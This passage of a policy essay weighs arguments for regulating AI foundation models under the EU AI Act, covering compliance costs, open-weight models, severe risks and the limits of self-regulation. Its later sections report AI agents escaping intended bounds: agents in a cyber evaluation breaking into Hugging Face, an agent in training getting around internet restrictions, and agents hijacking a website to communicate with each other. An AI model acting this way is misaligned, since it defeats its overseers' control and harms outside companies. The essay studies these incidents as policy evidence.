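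The difference is so large that the conclusion holds despite most of these omissions. With 1,000 customers, the developer's evaluation pays for itself if it saves each of them just over €100 of work. With five customers, it would have to save each of them more than €20,000. The argument is therefore strong for models that many products depend on and weak for models with few users. This fits Stanford CRFM's proposal to set the upper tier by a model's impact better than it fits the Spanish plan to use computing power. The president of the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, the association behind *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation*, similarly said that the law should cover base models only if they dominate the market.

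### Fewer than 20 developers

The Future Society's figures from December 2023 support the broader letter's estimate of fewer than 20 regulated companies. The think tank counted six companies with models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of computation): Anthropic, Baidu, Google, Inflection, Microsoft and OpenAI. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, it listed only OpenAI and, still to be confirmed, Inflection. The estimate was therefore cautious, as long as the law set the threshold for its upper tier in this range. Article 28b had no threshold and would have applied to many more companies.

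More recent counts are less reliable. In May 2026, Tech Jacks Solutions published a secondhand report that Epoch AI data showed more than 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP. That figure counts models rather than developers, and the six companies counted in 2023 had ten models between them. At the same ratio, 30 models would come from about 18 developers, or perhaps fewer, since the leading companies keep releasing new models. The figure of 20 may still hold for the most capable models, but by a much smaller margin.

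It almost certainly does not hold for everyone with duties under the adopted law. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's guidelines use 10²³ FLOP as an indicative threshold for general-purpose models that generate language, or images or video from text. That is a hundredth of Tech Jacks Solutions' cut-off and a tenth of the level at which The Future Society found six companies in 2023.

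Regulating so few developers has a drawback that the signatories did not discuss in the published passages. A downstream company gets no protection if it builds on a model that the rules don't cover. Hacker thought that models of around 10²⁴ FLOP already had significant safety and security risks, and that developers were making smaller models increasingly capable. His example was Mixtral, which Mistral released two days after the political agreement and which rivalled GPT-3.5 on many benchmarks. A higher threshold leaves more companies to deal with flaws in other developers' models on their own, which the letters were meant to prevent.

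### What compliance would have cost

The most detailed published estimate of the cost of complying with Article 28b comes from The Future Society, whose founder, Nicolas Miailhe, had signed the op-ed in *Le Monde*. For a model of 10²⁴ FLOP, it calculated €362,500 for internal evaluation, assuming five extra employees working for three months at San Francisco salaries. It added the cost of outside evaluation and €360,000 for documentation and a quality management system (a company's procedures for checking its own compliance). The total was about €824,000, or 1.34 per cent of the total investment in the model. The equivalent figures were 0.22 per cent of the €457 million investment in GPT-4 and 0.07 per cent of the investment in a model of 10²⁶ FLOP.

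The percentages look small partly because The Future Society counted the full purchase price of the chips as investment in a single model, although a developer can use them again for the next one. *A law for foundation models* put the cost of training GPT-4 at over $100 million. The same compliance costs would be about 1 per cent of that, which is still not much. The Future Society's estimate also excludes the cost of any delay and some possibly expensive duties, such as examining the training data for bias and summarising the copyrighted material in it. Hacker cited "a new study" for a figure of roughly 1 per cent and concluded that Mistral and Aleph Alpha could afford it. He was very probably citing The Future Society, so this isn't independent confirmation.

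The burden would be proportionally much heavier for small developers, because most of these costs are almost as high for a small model as for a large one. On similar assumptions, a start-up that spends €5 million on a model would pay about 15 per cent of that sum, or a little less at European salaries. This would be a serious burden, and it supports Robert Habeck's concern about fixed costs, which the tiers were meant to address.

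Stanford CRFM assessed the cost of each disclosure duty it proposed. It judged that almost all of them would cost developers very little beyond what they already did, though describing data sources, summarising the data and reporting risks would cost somewhat more. It gave no sums and did not count lawyers' pay. It could not confidently price the duties for the upper tier, but expected their cost to be marginal compared with that of building and running such a model. It also asked developers who complained about the burden to say which duties were so onerous.

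On 23 November the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2023) warned that a firm with 50 employees could face compliance costs of well over €300,000 for a single AI product, and it supported limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency. But that estimate is for putting a product on the market, so exempting the models would not lower the cost, and might raise it if the firm had to investigate a model without the developer's help.

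The size of that figure was disputed. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes a critic of the Act counting the cost of setting up a quality management system, which runs to hundreds of thousands of euros. Commission staff called including this cost misleading because most companies making AI systems already had such a system. The Future Society's estimate includes it, at about €330,000, so on this point the estimate is not biased in favour of regulation.

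### Liability magnets and European competitiveness

The signatories of the broader letter predicted that without rules for developers, European companies using the models would become "liability magnets", because the 2021 design placed the high-risk duties on them. *A law for foundation models* warned that such a company could be fined up to 4 per cent of its worldwide turnover for flaws the developer had built into the model.

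Bengio and colleagues feared that European industry would be left solely responsible for unreliable models. They worried about sectors such as aircraft, cars and energy, where European companies have succeeded by making critical functions dependable. Computable reported that the signatories of the German letter were mainly concerned about small and medium-sized companies, which could not afford the liability risks and compliance costs of a potentially unsafe model.

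This is a good argument against exempting the models, but duties on developers would solve only part of the problem. Under the Parliament's text, the maker of the medical chatbot would have gained usable documentation and some assurance that somebody had tested the model, but it would have kept all its own duties, and a regulator could still have fined it. The complaint also continued after the Act was adopted with duties for developers. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation*, Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025) interviewed companies and civil-society organisations in September and October 2025. Their findings list "transfer of liability" and unclear responsibilities among the problems between developers and downstream companies. With 15 interviews and one workshop, the study cannot show how common these problems are.

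Cédric O expected the regulation itself to harm European companies. In a LinkedIn post quoted by The Innovator, he wrote that regulating foundation models would probably hinder European ones and keep all European companies from using models as good as those of their foreign competitors. He thought it could be the "final nail in the coffin" for Europe's technological sovereignty.

His point about access shows a gap in the signatories' economic case. They wanted to regulate a handful of mostly foreign developers, any of which could decide not to operate in Europe. A compliance cost of around 1 per cent seems unlikely to drive a developer out of such a large market. Legal risk might be a better reason to stay away, and Stanford CRFM acknowledged that disclosing data sources could create that risk.

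O's prediction about European developers has not come true so far, but this is an imperfect test because the adopted duties are weaker than those in Article 28b. Mensch said in March 2025 that the Act may have been premature and too focused on technology, but that it was "in a workable state" and was not Europe's biggest problem (Bertuzzi, *EU's AI regulation is far from ideal but is 'workable,' Mistral CEO*, 2025). Four months later, his company joined a call to pause the Act for two years (MLex, *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act*, 2025).

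Bengio and colleagues had predicted the opposite, that compliance would mark European developers as trustworthy and give them a competitive advantage. Both this advantage and the disproportionate burden on small companies came up in interviews by Hacker, Kilian and Costas. Both effects are probably real, but for different companies.

### Open-weight models

The letters' argument is weakest for open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. The passages Marcus reproduced do not mention these models, although Mistral, the company France was most eager to protect, released Mixtral this way.

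With an open-weight model, the medical firm would depend much less on the developer. It could examine the model directly, keep using the same version as long as it liked, and train it further on clinical texts, which might correct the flaw about heart attacks. But it would still know nothing about the original training data unless the developer described it. A small firm may also lack the skill to make such repairs, as the Mozilla Foundation suggested when it wrote that some downstream companies might not be able to fix flaws built into a model.

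Undoing safeguards seems to be easier than repairing flaws. Hacker wrote in 2023 that people who download a model can remove its safety layers quite easily, and even inadvertently. If that is right, the medical firm could accidentally weaken the safeguards while trying to get better answers about heart attacks, and someone with worse intentions could remove them deliberately. This would undercut the German letter's claim that only developers can comprehensively address a model's risks, since perhaps nobody can once the weights are public.

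Fixing a flaw at the source saves less when the developer of an open-weight model finds it after release. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't recall the copies people already have, whereas the developer of a closed model can correct the flaw at any time for all its customers. Testing before release is therefore more important for open-weight models, and continuing duties are close to meaningless for them. Article 28b required appropriate levels of safety "throughout its lifecycle", including for models under open-source licences, which no developer could promise for copies that strangers had altered.

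Hacker concluded that the law should forbid the full release of models above a certain amount of training compute, for instance 10²³ FLOP, at least until researchers knew how to build in safeguards that last. People would instead use such models on the developer's computers. This would restore control, but the medical firm could no longer inspect and repair the model, and more companies would depend on a few suppliers, which is what made a single flaw so dangerous.

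Ng, by contrast, considered even reporting requirements onerous for organisations that release open models, and warned that countries other than the United States would find it harder to catch up if regulation slowed these models down. LeCun, whose employer released open models, stressed that they encourage competition, according to The Decoder. In *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*, Stability AI, also a developer of open models, wanted duties in proportion to how people use a model, but accepted robust oversight of models that a company releases commercially.

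A more workable division makes each company responsible for what it controlled. Teichmann (2026) makes a similar proposal, which distinguishes the original developer from companies that train the model further, build it into products or use it. It allocates duties according to control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. Under such a rule, the developer would have to examine its data, document the model and test it before release, including how easily the safeguards can be removed. The medical firm would be responsible for any safeguards that its own training had weakened.

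This does not stop people who deliberately remove the safeguards and whom no regulator can find. The only duty that could stop them is a limit on publishing the model's weights at all, which would be far stricter than anything in the published passages of the letters.

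## Severe risks and loss of control in the appeals

How strict the duties on developers should be depends partly on how much damage a model could do. A government could easily justify banning the publication of weights if the result could be an epidemic, but would struggle to do so if the worst result were a chatbot that gets its facts wrong. The signatories of the German letter wrote that severe risks left in the model could threaten "the safety of millions of people", and that "even a single unsafe model could cause risks to public safety". They did not explain how in the published passages.

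A model could endanger that many people in at least three ways:

- misuse, when someone uses the model to make a weapon or to attack computer systems;
- systemic failure, when so many products and institutions depend on the model that a flaw in it does damage throughout society, although nobody intended any;
- loss of control, when the model acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot stop or correct it.

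Somebody can believe in one of these dangers and dismiss the others, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the rest.

### What the signatories wrote

The table shows how each appeal described these dangers. For the two joint letters, it covers the passages that Marcus and Bareis published.

| Text (2023) | Misuse | Systemic failure | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcus's first post, about 10 November | Absent; only "every bad thing" from generative AI | Absent | Absent |
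| Marcus's own letter, 20 November | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| The broader letter | Absent | "single point of failure for thousands of downstream applications" | Absent |
| Op-ed by Bengio and colleagues, 27 November | Disinformation and fraud; no weapons | Effects that could go as far as threatening democracies | Absent, unless "actions non désirées" (unwanted actions) counts |
| The German letter, 28 November | Not named | Not named | Absent |
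| Marcus's post, 28 November | "cybercrime" and "new bioweapons" | Absent | "runaway AI, if it's really a thing" |

The German letter's phrase about millions of people could describe an ordinary flaw as well as a catastrophe. If 10 million people used a medical chatbot that gave dangerous advice to one user in 10,000, all 10 million would be at risk and about 1,000 would receive dangerous advice. This could happen even though nobody had built a weapon and the company could switch the chatbot off at any time.

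The drafters may have been thinking of misuse. They listed the design of a model's guardrails among the things that only developers know, and developers build guardrails largely to stop users from getting dangerous help. However, Computable's report put the worry about smaller companies before safety, though that order may be the journalist's own.

The signatories of the broader letter explained their fear more clearly. They described the risk as "systemic, not yet fully understood" because thousands of applications could fail together. A hypothetical example shows how this differs from many separate failures. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use a different model, and every model has a 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. On average, ten hospitals will have a flawed model, and they can send their patients to the other 990. If all 1,000 hospitals use the same model, the average is still ten,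 but there is a 99 per cent chance that no hospital is affected and a 1 per cent chance that all of them are, leaving nowhere to send patients.

The calculation exaggerates the difference somewhat. Separate models may well share flaws because developers train them on similar data, and some of the hospitals using a common model would probably notice the problem before it hurt anyone. Still, there is a real reason to treat widely used models as a special risk, even if they are not very intelligent. The Future of Life Institute made the same argument, calling foundation models a "single failure point".

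The signatories of the broader letter listed a lack of robustness, explainability and trustworthiness as dangers for citizens, which are the faults of unreliable software. They also wrote about managing the risks of "current powerful models", so their argument did not depend on what later models might be able to do.

Bengio and colleagues went further in *Le Monde*, predicting a "tsunami" of disinformation, fraud and cybersecurity accidents in the coming years. They called the race to develop generative AI frantic and in many ways reckless. Disinformation and fraud are misuse, but on this scale they would also be a systemic problem, which is presumably why the signatories thought democracy was at stake. The signatories also mentioned unwanted actions, which could include a model resisting its developer or deleting the wrong file, but they did not say which they meant.

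Neither bioweapons nor runaway AI appears in the published passages of the letters. Only Marcus named weapons, in his own commentary on the letters. He added in a footnote that existing laws covered a tiny fraction of the harms he listed. His readers could easily have taken bioweapons and runaway AI for themes of the letters, especially since The Innovator repeated his list in its article on the dispute.

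The joint letters therefore rested on severe risk, but hardly on the risk of mass death or human extinction. Their most explicit argument was about systemic failure.

### The letter of 24 October

Bengio, Hinton and Russell had been much blunter five weeks earlier. On 24 October 2023, a week before the AI safety summit in Britain, they and other researchers published a letter about the most advanced AI systems. The Next Web's *‘We may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI,’ warn top academics* (2023) quoted its central warning that "we may irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems, rendering human intervention ineffective". The signatories thought models could develop abilities nobody had programmed into them, and described dangers ranging from cybercrime and social manipulation to large-scale loss of the biosphere and human extinction.

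They wanted companies and governments to spend at least a third of their AI research and development funding on safety and ethics, Mukherjee reported for Reuters in *Nobel laureate among group of top scientists to pen letter warning countries* (2023). They also wanted governments to make companies legally liable for reasonably foreseeable and preventable harms from their most advanced systems.

Liability is poorly suited to the worst of these dangers. It works because a company that expects to pay for damage will try to avoid it, but no company could pay for an irreversible loss of control, and there might be nobody left to sue. Duties that a developer must meet before release would work much better against such a danger. In that respect, the duties called for in the November letters would be more useful than the liability rule in the October letter, even though the November letters hardly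 mentioned catastrophe.

Nothing suggests that Bengio, Hinton and Russell had changed their minds by November. The published record does not show why the joint letters left out loss of control, or whether anyone proposed including it. The subject did come up elsewhere in the debate about the Act. In the same weeks, *Europe's imperative to shape a safe AI future*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, warned that foundation models could soon pose "a serious risk of misuse and perhaps even loss of control", and gave this as a reason to keep the models in the Act.

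The plainer wording made the appeals easier to support, whether or not the drafters intended this. Marcus could sign without deciding whether runaway AI was possible. An official in Berlin who regarded human extinction as science fiction could accept every premise, because the argument depended only on there being some severe risk that arises in the model and that downstream companies cannot remove. The wording also suited the AI Act. Stanford CRFM pointed out that the Act's purpose and legal basis lay in product safety, and product safety law deals with flawed products.

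The appeals covered misuse, systemic failure and loss of control, but this breadth made them vague, because each danger calls for a different rule. If misuse is the main worry, the heavier duties should depend on a model's capabilities, since even a model with a few hundred users can be dangerous. If it is systemic failure, they should depend on how many people and products rely on the model, which is roughly what Stanford CRFM proposed. Loss of control could begin in the developer's laboratory before release, so Article 28b, which did not cover unreleased models, would have been weak protection against it. The German letter did not make clear which of these rules officials should write.

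### Speculative risks and present harms

Opponents and some supporters of regulation distrusted talk of severe risks, for different reasons. Arthur Mensch of Mistral thought the risks had not appeared. In the statement Willison reproduced, he wrote of foundation models that "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework".

Supporters of regulation worried more that politicians would spend their limited time on imagined catastrophes and might neglect the people whom AI was already harming, such as job applicants rejected by a biased system. The AI Now Institute presented a policy brief with more than 50 signatories, arguing that general-purpose models had already caused "demonstrated and wide-ranging harms". Mark Surman, the president of the Mozilla Foundation, said in support of the brief that people should focus on regulation and not be distracted by hype. Bareis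 accused large technology companies of using an "alarmist and messianic narrative" to pressure regulators. He quoted the German letter in support of his own argument, so he evidently did not consider it part of that narrative.

The charge of distracting from present harms does not fit these letters well, though it is reasonable against some warnings about AI. The letters barely mention the supposedly distracting dangers, and the critics who cared most about present harms wanted much the same rules. Shrishak (2023), in *Not regulating AI should be out of the question*, argued for binding duties on developers from the standpoint of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, without appealing to extinction. A rejected job applicant would have benefited from Article 28b's duty to examine training data for bias, and people threatened by misuse from its safety and security requirements.

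The objection is stronger against the tiered approach, which the broader letter supported. If the heavier duties apply only to the most capable models, a less capable model can still do ordinary damage under light rules or none. Shrishak's main example was a model that Mistral released in September 2023 and that, in the company's own words, had no moderation mechanism. Within days, people showed that it would give detailed instructions for ethnic cleansing. The Future Society's count of companies with very large models that December did not include Mistral, so a threshold based on computing power would probably have spared this model the heavier duties. Anyone who cared mainly about present harms had good reason to prefer the Parliament's single list of duties.

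Shrishak's example also partly answers Mensch, since it concerns the behaviour of Mistral's own model. But it shows only that the model would provide the instructions, not that they would have helped a murderer or that he could not have found them elsewhere. For severe misuse, the important question is how much more a person can do with the model than without it, which researchers call uplift. There was very little published evidence on uplift in November 2023, so Mensch's scepticism was defensible on that narrower point.

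The lack of proof of severe risks was a weak reason to leave the models out of the Act. Stanford CRFM expected the Act to take effect around 2025 or 2026, so the negotiators were writing rules for models that did not exist yet. *A law for foundation models* noted that such models could have abilities their developers had not envisioned. Waiting for proof would have meant waiting for the first disaster, and then a few more years for legislation. Early rules also carry a risk, because legislators who misjudge the danger will impose the wrong duties. The adjustable threshold that Stanford CRFM wanted would reduce that risk, although a threshold based on impact would catch a dangerous model with few users too late.

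### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The evidence since then is strongest on misuse for cyberattacks. *Europäische KI-Cybersouveränität* (2026), a letter to German policymakers dated 7 May 2026, described recent tests by the AI Security Institute, a British government body. In these tests, models including Anthropic's Mythos carried out complex, multi-step attacks on company networks on their own for the first time. The letter's senders wanted the German authorities to act, so they had a reason to stress the most alarming results.

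The German letter claimed that a single unsafe model could cause risks to public safety. For cyberattacks, this now looks correct, and developers' own declarations support it. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber capabilities, the highest in the company's risk framework. OpenAI set this threshold and judged the result itself, and a dangerous capability is not the same as an actual attack, but the letter claimed only that such a model could cause risks.

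Even part of the industry has come to treat the danger as real. In June 2026 the KI Bundesverband, the German association of AI companies, called in *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* for a national AI safety institute to prepare the country for AI-supported cyberattacks, which it described as technologically possible. It also wanted Germany and Europe to build their own AI systems for cyber defence. Its members might sell such systems, so it has a commercial interest in the issue.

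The evidence on biological weapons is much less clear. A randomised trial published in February 2026 tested whether AI models helped novices with laboratory biology and found no statistically significant improvement. This is the most direct evidence available because the trial measured what people managed to do rather than how well a model answered questions. The result counts against the fear that anyone with a chatbot could make a pathogen, but it applies only to the mid-2025 models tested and does not rule out a moderate effect.

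Developers have been more worried, partly because they ask a different question. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international group of experts chaired by Bengio, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted such weapons, which is much weaker evidence than finding such help. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is compatible with the trial, since a tool that doesn't help beginners can still help a trained team. The new bioweapons Marcus mentioned therefore remain a plausible worry, but no case has been demonstrated.

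The broader letter described systemic failure more fully than any other danger, but these tests and declarations provide the least evidence about it. Neither a laboratory trial of novices nor a cyber evaluation can show what would happen if a thousand hospitals relied on one flawed model. The plausibility of systemic failure still depends mostly on the general argument about shared flaws and on how concentrated the market for models becomes.

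The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently, though they were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. Bengio's role in the report makes this a notable concession from a signatory of the October letter, even if the judgment was not his alone. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cyber evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outsider had told them to do this, so the breach bears on misuse only indirectly, by confirming that such agents can attack a real company. It bears more directly on loss of control, since the agents acted outside the test to which OpenAI meant to confine them. OpenAI moved to contain them once it found out, so this was not the irreversible loss of control that Bengio, Hinton and Russell had warned of in October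 2023. But the breach happened during a developer's own testing, where duties that begin with a model's release may come too late.

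## The case against self-regulation

Before a model's release, its developer is usually the only one who can notice a danger and stop. The signatories of the German letter did not think the public could count on developers to do so unless the law required it. In the passage that Marcus reproduced, they reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Self-regulation is likely to fall "dramatically" short of the standards that foundation models need.
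2. A consensus on self-regulation is "vulnerable", presumably because any company can abandon it.
3. One unsafe model is enough to endanger the public.
4. The law must therefore ensure that the models are safe.

The signatories had two complaints about self-regulation. A code may demand too little, so that a company can follow it and still release an unsafe model, or a company may ignore a good code. The published passages give no evidence for either complaint, but arithmetic supports the second. If all 20 developers the broader letter had in mind sign a good code, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it, the chance that all 20 keep it is only about 36 per cent.

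Companies break laws too, so the same arithmetic applies to the signatories' own solution. A law can make each company more likely to comply, but it cannot "ensure" safety in the sense the signatories seem to have wanted. If a law raised the likelihood of each company complying from 95 to 99 per cent, the chance of at least one offender would fall from 64 to 18 per cent, which would be a large improvement.

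### A two-company illustration

Companies might break a code of conduct even if they would all be better off if everyone kept it. The table shows this for two competing developers, A and B. The figures are invented for illustration and give A's yearly profits in millions of euros. B faces the same choices.

| Company A's choice | A's profit if B keeps the code | A's profit if B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
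| Keep the code | 8 | 3 |
| Cut corners, no penalty | 10 | 5 |
| Cut corners, expected penalty of 5 | 5 | 0 |

Without a penalty, A earns 2 million more by cutting corners, whatever B does, because it releases its model sooner. The same is true for B. Both therefore cut corners and earn 5 million each, although each would earn 8 million if both followed the code. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the simplest kind of collective-action problem, in which each party's best choice leaves everyone worse off.

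If a regulator catches half of all offenders and fines them 10 million each, breaking the code costs 5 million on average. Keeping the code then becomes the better choice for A whatever B does. A also has less reason to worry about B, which faces the same fine.

The penalty works only if it costs a company more on average than the 2 million it gains by cutting corners. With a fine of 10 million, the regulator would have to catch more than one offender in five. If it caught one in ten, both companies would still cut corners, just as they would under a voluntary code. The signatories' argument therefore supports only a law that is enforced.

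The table leaves out harm to everyone else. If criminals use a model to attack hospitals, the hospitals and their patients suffer most of the harm. Companies that write their own code of conduct have little reason to make it strict enough to prevent such harm, even if they all intend to follow it. This is probably the best support for the signatories' claim that codes would demand too little.

The illustration also assumes that the companies compete only once. Real developers compete for years, and B could respond to A's cheating by cheating too. A would then gain 2 million in the first year and lose 3 million in every later year, so it might decide to follow the code. But B would have to find out that A is cheating, which is difficult when the cheating consists of skipping an internal test. If B did retaliate, the public would have two unsafe models instead of one.

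### The OpenAI board crisis

Marcus saw the crisis at OpenAI as evidence against self-regulation. Unusually, the board of a non-profit controlled the company and could dismiss its chief executive. The board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it, and most of the staff threatened to leave. By 22 November Altman was returning as chief executive, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving.

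Marcus wrote before the crisis ended, and its outcome strengthened his case. OpenAI's board formally had more power to restrain the company than most boards have, but when it used that power against the wishes of staff and investors, its decision lasted only five days. A safety code that depended on such a board could have failed when the board lost control, whereas legal duties would have bound OpenAI regardless of who controlled the company.

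Marcus wrote that nobody could rely "purely" on companies to regulate themselves, and the crisis at OpenAI is enough to support that limited claim. The crisis does not show that OpenAI broke a safety rule or released a dangerous model. The board did not cite the safety of any particular model as its reason for firing Sam Altman, and a dispute at one company is weak evidence about the others.

### What the three governments could answer

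Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* called "mandatory self-regulation" an oxymoron, and Bareis asked how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions. But a government can require companies to have a code but let them decide much of its content. The German digital industry association Bitkom, which supported the non-paper, called this "regulated self-regulation", which is a clearer name. Bareis also wrote that nobody outside the companies would check whether they followed their principles, although the three governments had suggested a body that could do so.

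The governments' plan for later sanctions answers the German letter better, because companies that expect a future penalty may behave well now. But Italy, France and Germany would have considered sanctions only if developers left reported breaches uncorrected. Company A could cut corners, wait for a complaint, correct the breach and keep the extra profit. Stricter legislation is also a weak threat to any one company, because it would burden companies whether or not they had kept the code.

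Flexibility is a stronger point in favour of codes. ChatGPT had left the Commission's draft of the AI Act out of date, and a year later the negotiators still had not agreed on a response. The three governments hoped that European standards would give the rules "adaptive capacity". In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and pursue aims other than avoiding legal trouble. Companies can also apply the same practices in countries with different legal systems. A legislature can keep part of this flexibility by writing the duty and the penalty into law and leaving the technical details to a code, as the adopted AI Act does with its Code of Practice.

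Companies also have commercial reasons to be safe. If a scandal would cost a company more in lost customers than it would save by cutting corners, the company has no reason to cut them, with or without a law. This should work well for faults that customers notice, such as wrong answers, but badly for harm to people who are not customers. A hospital that suffers a cyberattack may never learn which model the attackers used, and if it was never the developer's customer, it cannot punish the developer by taking its business elsewhere.

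### How companies kept their promises to the White House

In 2023 the US government obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous capabilities, protect the models' weights from theft and publish reports on what the models could and could not do. The commitments included no monitoring and no penalty for breaking them.

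Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company received a point if, by the end of 2024, it had published enough evidence that it had met the indicator. Two researchers scored every case separately. They agreed in about 76 per cent of cases and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

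The average score was 52 per cent in the preprint. In the published version, Wang and colleagues give 54 per cent in the abstract and 53.3 per cent in the results. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent. Eleven companies scored zero for protecting model weights.

The researchers scored what companies disclosed, and most of the commitments did not require disclosure, so the result does not mean that companies broke half their promises. A company may protect its model weights well without saying how. Some signatories hardly develop models, so a promise to protect weights made little sense for them. In other respects the scoring was generous. Many companies received full marks on watermarking partly because they made no images or audio to watermark.

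The results on public reporting are stronger evidence, because here the companies had promised to publish. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which also helps advertise the models. But OpenAI, the highest-scoring company, received no point for reporting its models' limitations or the uses they were suited to. Both closely match examples the three governments gave of what a model card might contain. OpenAI may still have published something on these subjects, since researchers also gave no point when they found too little documentation. Even so, this is the pattern one would expect if companies most readily disclose what helps them sell.

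The largest developers did better than the rest. The six that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74 per cent, against about 40 per cent for the other ten companies. Since the broader letter proposed regulating only the largest developers, the overall average understates how well the companies it was concerned with did. But an average of 74 per cent is not very reassuring if one unsafe model is enough to cause harm.

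The study had no comparison group of companies under a legal duty, and Wang and colleagues wrote that there was still little evidence on whether voluntary or mandatory rules work better. In favour of voluntary commitments, they noted that the US government rescinded President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, including its mandatory requirements, while nobody revoked the companies' commitments. A binding rule can disappear when a government changes, though repealing an EU regulation is much harder than revoking an executive order.

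### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a safety policy in September 2023, two months before the dispute over the AI Act. The company said it would not train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this as an unconditional promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

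In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the promise always had exceptions. The original policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency. The second version, from October 2024, had a broader exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent safeguards. On 24 February 2026 the company dropped the implied promise to pause.

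Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". If one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible company would lose its ability to do safety research. Company A is in this position in the table when it keeps the code while B cuts corners, and A earns 3 million. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive said that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

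This closely fits the German letter's reasoning, and it comes from a company that had tried self-regulation more seriously than most. Anthropic even wrote that having third parties govern all the relevant developers was probably the best way to put its recommendations for the industry into practice. It weakened its promise because it expected competitors to be careless, though it wrote that they had not yet forced it to choose.

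Competition may not explain the whole change. Williams and Freund accepted that competition was a real problem but thought Anthropic could have made more commitments that did not depend on its rivals, such as assigning a minimum number of staff to its safety goals or requiring board approval before releasing very capable models. These would have been a small burden. They also noted that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular reports on its models' risks, including some models it used only internally. On balance, they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would probably not have kept.

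The old policy had another defect that the table does not show. Anthropic judged for itself whether a model had reached a dangerous level, and it had a reason to answer no because a yes would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. An outside evaluator would have less reason to answer no, if the company did not choose and pay it.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July 2026, according to its own list of versions. No legislature could have revised a law that often in under five months. Defenders of codes call this flexibility, but a company can also use it to remove a commitment just before that commitment becomes expensive.

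### The pauses of August and September 2026

Both OpenAI and Anthropic then stopped some of their work without an order from a regulator. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic reported on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

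OpenAI went further in September. After an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, the company announced that it would pause most other training and testing of its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests.

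The simple table predicts no pauses or shelved releases, so it must leave out something that matters to companies, most likely the damage a public failure would do to them. Most of the pauses followed an incident that had already embarrassed the company or was about to. The shelved release is the best evidence for self-regulation, since OpenAI apparently gave up revenue because of its own tests, before the public could use the model.

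Yet each company decided for itself what to stop and for how long. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it ended the hold on its largest training run. It said it would resume the work it paused in September once it was confident in its additional safeguards, which outsiders had no way to judge. The pauses also came a year after California adopted SB 53, a safety law for the most advanced models, and while politicians were discussing stricter rules. They are therefore poor evidence of how companies would behave if they had no legislation to fear.

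Outsiders also relied on the companies to tell them what had gone wrong. According to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in the spring and used it as a bulletin board for other agents. Company officials knew for weeks and kept it quiet. The non-paper's system for reporting breaches would have helped little, since outsiders could not report a breach they did not know about.

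Together with Anthropic's change of policy, these cases suggest that a pledge with no legal force does influence a company, especially after a public failure. But the company decides what the pledge requires and whether it has kept it, and may withdraw it when keeping it becomes more burdensome. The German letter was right that the public could not rely on companies to restrain themselves, though it was too pessimistic if it meant that they never would.

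### OpenAI's request for binding rules

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI itself called on the US Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, wrote that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments" (Lehane, 2026). OpenAI wanted common testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity requirements and compulsory reporting of serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, OpenAI's list also included evaluations that a model would have to pass before deployment.

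OpenAI had taken a different position a year earlier. In a letter about California's plans for an AI safety law, OpenAI (2025) asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a US federal agency. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* reported that the company now supported four Californian bills, including some it had previously lobbied against.

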